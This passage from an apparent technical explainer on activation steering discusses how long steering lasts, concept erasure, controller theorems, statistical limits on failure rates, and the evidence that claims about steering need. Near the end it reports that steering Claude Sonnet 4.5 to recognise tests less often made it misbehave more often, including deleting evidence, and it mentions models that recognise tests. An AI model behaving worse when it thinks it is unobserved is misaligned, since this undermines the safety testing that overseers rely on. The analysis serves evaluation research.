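Steering might fade less than a system prompt, because the program adds the vector again at every token, while the system prompt becomes a smaller and smaller part of the text. But the activations it adds the vector to also change. Gilg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lampinen and colleagues, which found that the way a model represents factuality can reorganise during a conversation to fit the role the model is playing. A vector or strength chosen for the first turn may therefore be wrong by the fiftieth. Honesty steering held up over five turns, but that is a short conversation.

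When a model works with tools, it faces a new task and a growing context of file contents, error messages and search results, which may look nothing like the text in the contrast pairs. The multi-turn tool tests described earlier had too few successes to show much about whether steering lasts. They also can't show what happens over several hours of coding, where even unsteered models can drift.

A developer can test whether the change holds in long sessions by recording them and stopping each one at, for example, steps 5, 50 and 200. At each point, the model faces the same decision with steering on and off, such as whether to tell the user that a test has failed. The comparison is fair because everything before the decision is identical. But steering from the start would also have changed the earlier steps, so the developer should run some complete sessions as well.

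### Later checkpoints

A developer who updates a model would like to keep using the old vector. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They built vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in OLMo-3-7B's pretraining, the stage in which it learned to predict text, and used them to steer the finished chat model.

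The earliest usable vectors came from 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished model. Vectors from later checkpoints generally had stronger effects. Humour was the slowest trait to develop and barely appeared by the end of pretraining. A second model, Apertus-8B, showed broadly the same pattern.

The old vectors worked even though they pointed in quite different directions from the later ones. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vectors from the end of pretraining, so a push of 10 units along one of the earliest vectors moves an activation about 9.5 units perpendicular to the later direction. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that an old vector has stopped working, but this much perpendicular movement is a good reason to repeat the tests for side effects.

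The same steering strength can also have a different effect after an update. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering towards evil and sycophancy had much less effect after DPO, the stage of training on preferred and rejected answers. They set the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length in the model they were steering, so a change in that length doesn't explain the difference. A developer should therefore test the old vector at several strengths before replacing it.

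The study covers four traits in fairly small models. It also follows the usual training from pretrained model to chat model, which may disturb persona vectors less than fine-tuning on unusual data would. The honesty direction in Llama largely survived fine-tuning on bad financial advice, but fine-tuning can undo edits that build steering into the weights.

### Other models and mixtures of experts

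Separately trained models generally arrange their activations differently, so a vector from one is usually meaningless in another, even if their activations have the same length. Knowledge of which behaviours are easy to steer may still carry over. Tan and colleagues found that steerability in Llama and Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77 across behaviours under the original prompts and 0.59 under new ones. If a behaviour is hard to steer in one model, the developer should expect difficulty in the next. However, this evidence comes from only two models, both old, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the pattern of natural, steerable and intractable traits carries over to other models or survives fine-tuning.

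Mixture-of-experts models are a particular concern because many large models now use this design. Their layers contain many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A push that changes which experts the router picks could replace part of the computation instead of gradually adjusting it.

Gilg and colleagues tried their preference direction on Qwen-3.5-122B, a mixture-of-experts model, and none of their methods produced an effect like the one in Gemma, even though the probe predicted preferences better in Qwen. They suggest the mixture-of-experts design as a possible reason, but Qwen is also much larger than Gemma, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. The design doesn't rule out steering, since other mixture-of-experts models have responded to it, including gpt-oss-20b and the 35B model in the study of agent traits. But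 these few results are a weak basis for predicting how a new mixture-of-experts model will respond.

### Whether changes made by training hold up

Training a trait into the weights doesn't guarantee that it will appear everywhere either. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". For example, efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't show whether steering generalises better or worse. But Anthropic has a great deal of experience in training a model's character, so its statement is a strong reason to give trained models the same held-out tests as steered ones.

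Some training does carry over to new situations, as Anthropic found with its documents about Claude's constitution. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports wider success. In that study, AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents could measure their progress on public safety benchmarks while trying to preserve the model's general abilities.

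The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with multi-turn conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger than the original. These results may look better than Lindsey's description because all ten problems already had good benchmarks, whereas a broad aim such as good character is much harder to measure. A steering study could use the same three tests, although the larger model would need its own vector.

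## What can be guaranteed

A developer can guarantee what steering does to an activation, but nobody can yet guarantee how the steered model will behave. Claims about steering rest on four kinds of assurance, the strongest of which apply to activations rather than behaviour: properties that follow from how the program works, theorems that depend on assumptions, statistical limits from tests, and arguments from the model's mechanism.

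### Guarantees by construction

When an activation's projection is below the floor, activation capping raises it to the floor. Apart from rounding error, the projection at that layer and token therefore can't be below the floor after capping, even for untested prompts. A developer can check this by logging the capped projections. Any value below the floor by more than rounding error means that the program has a bug.

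But the next layer can undo the cap's change. Suppose the assistant direction is (1, 0), the floor is 5, and an activation is (3, 4). The cap moves it to (5, 4). If the next layer subtracts half the second entry from the first, the activation becomes (3, 4) again. Capping several neighbouring layers makes this harder, but the published settings leave roughly the last ten layers of Qwen and Llama uncapped.

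Other directions can also carry the unwanted behaviour. The cap in this example never changes the second entry, so if that entry stands for distrust of users, the model stays just as distrustful. Something similar may explain why capping didn't reduce the suspicion Qwen learned from antisocial documents.

Steering does not change the weights, so a developer can also guarantee that switching it off restores the original model for any new conversation. In a conversation already under way, however, the steered replies remain in the context and can influence later ones.

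### What concept erasure proves

A stronger guarantee of this kind comes from concept erasure, which changes activations so that certain classifiers can't detect a concept in them. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. A linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output at the class average, so if the class averages are identical, its average output is the same for every class.

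Ordinary removal can already achieve this. In the earlier flattery example, the flattering answers averaged (4, 5) and the candid ones (1, 1). Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) moves both averages to (0.16, −0.12), so no linear probe can separate the two groups better than a constant guess would. The method in *LEACE* reaches the same goal with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by the average squared distance:

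h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part related to the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that ordinary removal is the special case in which the activations already average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so ordinary removal usually changes them more than necessary.

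Even before later layers act, the guarantee has a limit: a nonlinear probe could still detect the erased concept. Suppose that after erasure, every candid answer has a value of 0 along some other direction, while half of the flattering answers have a value of 3 and half have −3. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe fails, but squaring the values separates the groups perfectly. A transformer's later layers are nonlinear and could do something equivalent.

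The equality also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe fully trained on that same data must score an AUROC of 0.5. This score only confirms that the eraser was computed correctly, so a developer can't count it as a successful test of the erasure.

He and colleagues also found that a concept can remain readable within subgroups. The table shows how this could happen with flattery.

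| Answers | Medical questions | Other questions | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 2 (25% of them) | 0 (75%) | 0.5 |
| Candid | 1 (75% of them) | −1 (25%) | 0.5 |

The overall averages are equal, but flattering answers are 1 unit higher in each column, so anyone who knows the topic can tell the groups apart. He and colleagues prove that if two labels are associated, erasing one both overall and within the groups defined by the other destroys all linear information about the other. They studied images. In chest X-rays, erasing information about whether a chest tube was present left it detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The proof doesn't depend on the data being images, so the same conflict can arise in a language model.

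*LEACE* also introduces concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer in turn to keep later layers from rebuilding it. Each erasure still has the limits above. Concept scrubbing is also better suited to removing a concept than to strengthening one, so it can't make a model honest.

### A theorem about feedback

Engineers use feedback controllers to keep a car at a set speed or a room at a set temperature. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply the same idea to steering. The error r(k) at layer k is the difference between the average activation for prompts with the wanted property and the average for prompts without it. The program adds

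u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i × (sum of earlier errors) + K_d (r(k) − r(k − 1))

to the activations of the second group. The first term responds to the current error, the second to errors that persist, and the third to sudden changes. Nguyen and colleagues show that several common steering methods use only the first term.

For that simple case they prove a useful result. The error after each layer is

r(k + 1) = A(1 − K_p) r(k) + w(k)

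where A describes how the layer stretches small differences, and w collects everything the averages miss, such as differences between prompts. Suppose each layer doubles an error, the controller removes 80% of it, and w is always 0.3. An error of 5 becomes 2 × 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 = 2.3, then 1.22, then 0.79, and settles at 0.5. It never reaches zero, because w adds a new error at every layer.

More generally, if no layer stretches a difference by more than a factor of M, and q = M|1 − K_p| is below 1, then

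size of r(k) ≤ qᵏ × (size of r(0)) + (largest size of w) / (1 − q)

The intervals reported for Gemma-2-9B imply that M is about 4.3, which restricts K_p to between 0.77 and 1.23. For Gemma-2-2B, M is about 7.4 and the range is narrower. A measured M covers only the activations in the measurement, but the theorem requires a limit that holds everywhere the model operates. Many steering methods also add several times the difference of means at a single layer, which the theorem doesn't cover.

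The second term should remove the leftover error, but its stability proof expands a polynomial with the wrong sign, and the theorem as stated is false. For example, a one-dimensional model with A = −0.5, K_p = 1, K_i = 0.5 and K_d = 0 meets the stated conditions, but its error eventually grows by about 21% per layer. The proof for the full three-term controller relies on the same result, so it fails too.

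The counterexample depends on layers that reverse the error, and Nguyen and colleagues report that real layers did not reverse it along its initial direction. In their tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the second term brought the remaining error along that direction close to zero. The method may therefore work well, but the evidence for its stability is experimental.

Even a correct proof would bound only the average error. If one prompt has an error of 4 and another has −4, the average is zero although both are far from the target. The theorem also doesn't link activations to behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, the full controller cut toxic replies from 4.17% to 0.51% according to one classifier, and from 13.4% to 2.9% according to an LLM judge. These are large improvements, but the theorem doesn't predict them or guarantee that the next reply won't be toxic. The best method using only the first term reached 0.68%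 on the classifier, so the extra terms may have added little.

### Bounds for small pushes

The appendix to RealControlBench, the steering benchmark by Cai and colleagues, contains a theorem that does connect a push to the model's output. It applies to any score that changes smoothly with the activation, such as the logit of a particular token. If v has length 1, then

change in score = α × slope + remainder, where |remainder| ≤ ½Cα²

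The slope is the score's rate of change along v at the starting activation. C is a limit on how quickly that rate can change anywhere near the path of the push.

Suppose the slope is 0.3 and C is 0.1. At a strength of 2, the score must rise by 0.6, give or take 0.2. At a strength of 10, the predicted rise is 3, give or take 5, so the theorem can't rule out a fall. It guarantees a rise only at strengths below 6.

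Cai and colleagues use the same approach to find the direction that raises the target score fastest without initially changing another score, such as accuracy. If the target score rises fastest along (3, 4) and accuracy changes only along (1, 0), steering along (0, 1) raises the target by 4 per unit instead of 5 and initially leaves accuracy unchanged. If both scores depended on nearly the same direction, almost no gain would remain. Accuracy may still change at higher strengths, because the method considers only its slope at zero strength.

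Real models only partly meet these assumptions. Many use smooth functions throughout, so some value of C usually exists for a small region, but measuring curvature at a few points doesn't establish a limit for the whole region. The theorem also covers just one token and one layer. A logit is only a rough measure of honesty or good character, because these depend on whole replies.

The pushes used in practice are often large. For instruction following, tool use and safety, most of the benchmark's steering methods used pushes between 0.5 and 2.5 times as long as the activation itself, and kept applying them as the model wrote. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can become meaningless for large pushes, and recommend describing results as control under the tested conditions rather than a guarantee about the model.

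Cai and colleagues' comparison with prompting has a similar limit. If a prompt worked only by shifting one activation, the best steering vector of the same length as that shift, under the same constraint on side effects, would have at least as much initial effect. But a prompt also adds text that later layers can use directly. They prove that if this contribution is large enough, no single steering vector within the same constraints can do better than the prompt. They don't claim that this explains why prompting did so much better on their instruction-following test.

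### What a clean test result allows

A statistical bound on a model's failure rate can be calculated from its behaviour, without a theory of how the model works. Suppose a steered model has 1,000 independent conversations and never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.003, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%. When there are no failures, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of conversations.

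The true rate may be much lower, but the result is still consistent with about 30,000 failures in 10 million conversations. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the developer would need about 3 million conversations without a failure. Checking that many may be possible for harmless errors in heavily used products, but it is hard for rare harms that people must judge carefully.

Several common shortcuts weaken the bound:

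| What happened in the test | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent conversations, no failures | 0.30% |
| The same, but with one failure | 0.47% |
| No failures found, but the judge catches only 60% of failures | 0.50% |
| No failures, but the developer chose this setting from 20 tested on the same conversations | 0.60% |
| No failures, but the conversations come from 50 scenarios, each repeated 20 times with identical outcomes | 5.8% |

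The last row is an extreme case, but many steering studies do repeat a small number of scenarios.

The bound also covers only conversations like those in the sample. Suppose 2% of real conversations are of a kind the test left out, such as very long ones. The model could fail in all of them without affecting the test result, so the overall rate could be as high as 2.3%, or 230,000 failures in 10 million conversations. The gap between the test and real use widens when use changes after release, when users search for failures and when models recognise tests. A developer can narrow it by drawing the sample from real use and repeating the test as that use changes, but a random sample doesn't represent people who deliberately look for failures.

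### Why no prompt reproduces a steered activation

An argument from mechanism uses knowledge of a model's internals to predict its behaviour. For example, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less likely to recognise tests made it misbehave more often, which suggests that the unsteered model might also misbehave more often when it doesn't suspect a test. This argument assumes that the steered model resembles the unsteered model as it would be in some natural situation.

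In April 2026, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu showed in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost never exactly matches one that a prompt could produce. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Their activations are separate points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector almost surely moves an activation to a point outside that set.

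This is hard to prove because researchers usually compute the vector from the model itself, so it isn't random. Mishra and colleagues treat the distance between a steered activation and a natural one as a function of the model's weights. A smooth function of this kind is zero either for all weights or only for a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first possibility by constructing an example in which the distance isn't zero.

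The result covers difference-of-means vectors built from at least two prompts on each side, and it holds for both random starting weights and trained ones. Someone could choose a vector to make one steered activation match a natural one, but the activations would almost surely differ again at the next token.

The proof assumes smooth functions inside the model, exact real numbers and the same vector at every token. Computers round numbers, so the proof doesn't strictly rule out exact matches in practice. A test on a model with heavily rounded weights found no matches either, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. The theorem also doesn't directly cover capping, but the reasoning probably extends to it, because few natural activations would have a projection exactly equal to the floor.

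A larger limitation is that the theorem rules out only exact matches. Suppose an activation is a single number and prompts can produce every multiple of 0.001 across the range. A random push will almost surely move the activation to a point between two of these values, but never more than 0.0005 from the nearer one. The later layers might process that point and the nearer value almost identically. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones.

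Their experiments suggest that the gap can be large, though they used only three models with at most about a billion parameters, and 10 prompts for each of two vectors. An algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations succeeded on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers made it choose the closest token at each step, it usually recovered the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour.

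Many different activations can lead to the same words, so the paper goes too far when it describes steered *behaviour* as something no prompt produces. In one of its experiments, prompts with 32 or 64 worked examples made a model behave much as steering did, even though the model's activations moved further from the steered ones.

The result weakens safety inferences in both directions. A steered model's misbehaviour doesn't by itself show that any prompt would make the original model misbehave. The steered Claude may have deleted evidence because it no longer suspected a test, or because steering had put it in a state that no conversation could produce. Anthropic's random-feature controls make the second explanation less likely but can't exclude it. To show that users can cause the behaviour, an evaluator has to find a prompt that causes it.

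Tests of the original model can't establish that the steered model is safe, because no prompt in those tests could have produced the exact internal states that steering produces. This is another reason to run safety tests with steering on.

### What developers promise

Golden Gate Claude shows that a developer can serve a steered model to the public, but it was a demonstration and was not meant to make an assistant more dependable.

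OpenAI's accounts of its sycophancy and goblin problems, Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 and the Assistant Axis study don't state that a regular assistant runs with steering for character or honesty, and they don't promise any result from it. Companies may use steering without announcing it, but these documents give customers no commitment to rely on.

### What common claims require

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How far that evidence exists |
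|---|---|---|
| "The projection never falls below the floor." | A correct program that runs at every stated layer and token | Fully, apart from rounding error |
| "We can switch steering off." | Unchanged weights and a fresh conversation | Fully for steering while the model runs, but not for changes made by training |
| "We have removed the concept from the model." | Proof that no later layer can recover it, on new data and within subgroups | Proof covers linear classifiers on the data used to fit the eraser |
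| "The controller keeps the model stable." | Limits on every layer's response, and a link from average error to behaviour | A proof for the simplest controller's average error, with no link to behaviour |
| "A stronger push will have a predictable effect." | A limit on curvature over the whole range of strengths | A theorem for small pushes, but large ones need testing |
| "Steering makes the model more honest." | Held-out tests that separate honesty from accuracy, with random-direction controls | Good results in some open models, often without those controls |
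| "It fails in fewer than 0.3% of conversations." | At least 1,000 independent conversations drawn from real use, no failures and a reliable judge | Achievable, but most steering studies use benchmarks or simulated users |
| "The steered model did it, so users can make the original do it." | A prompt that produces the behaviour | Steering alone can't supply this evidence |
| "The assistant will always stay honest and in character." | A guarantee about behaviour for every possible conversation | None of the methods described here provides it |
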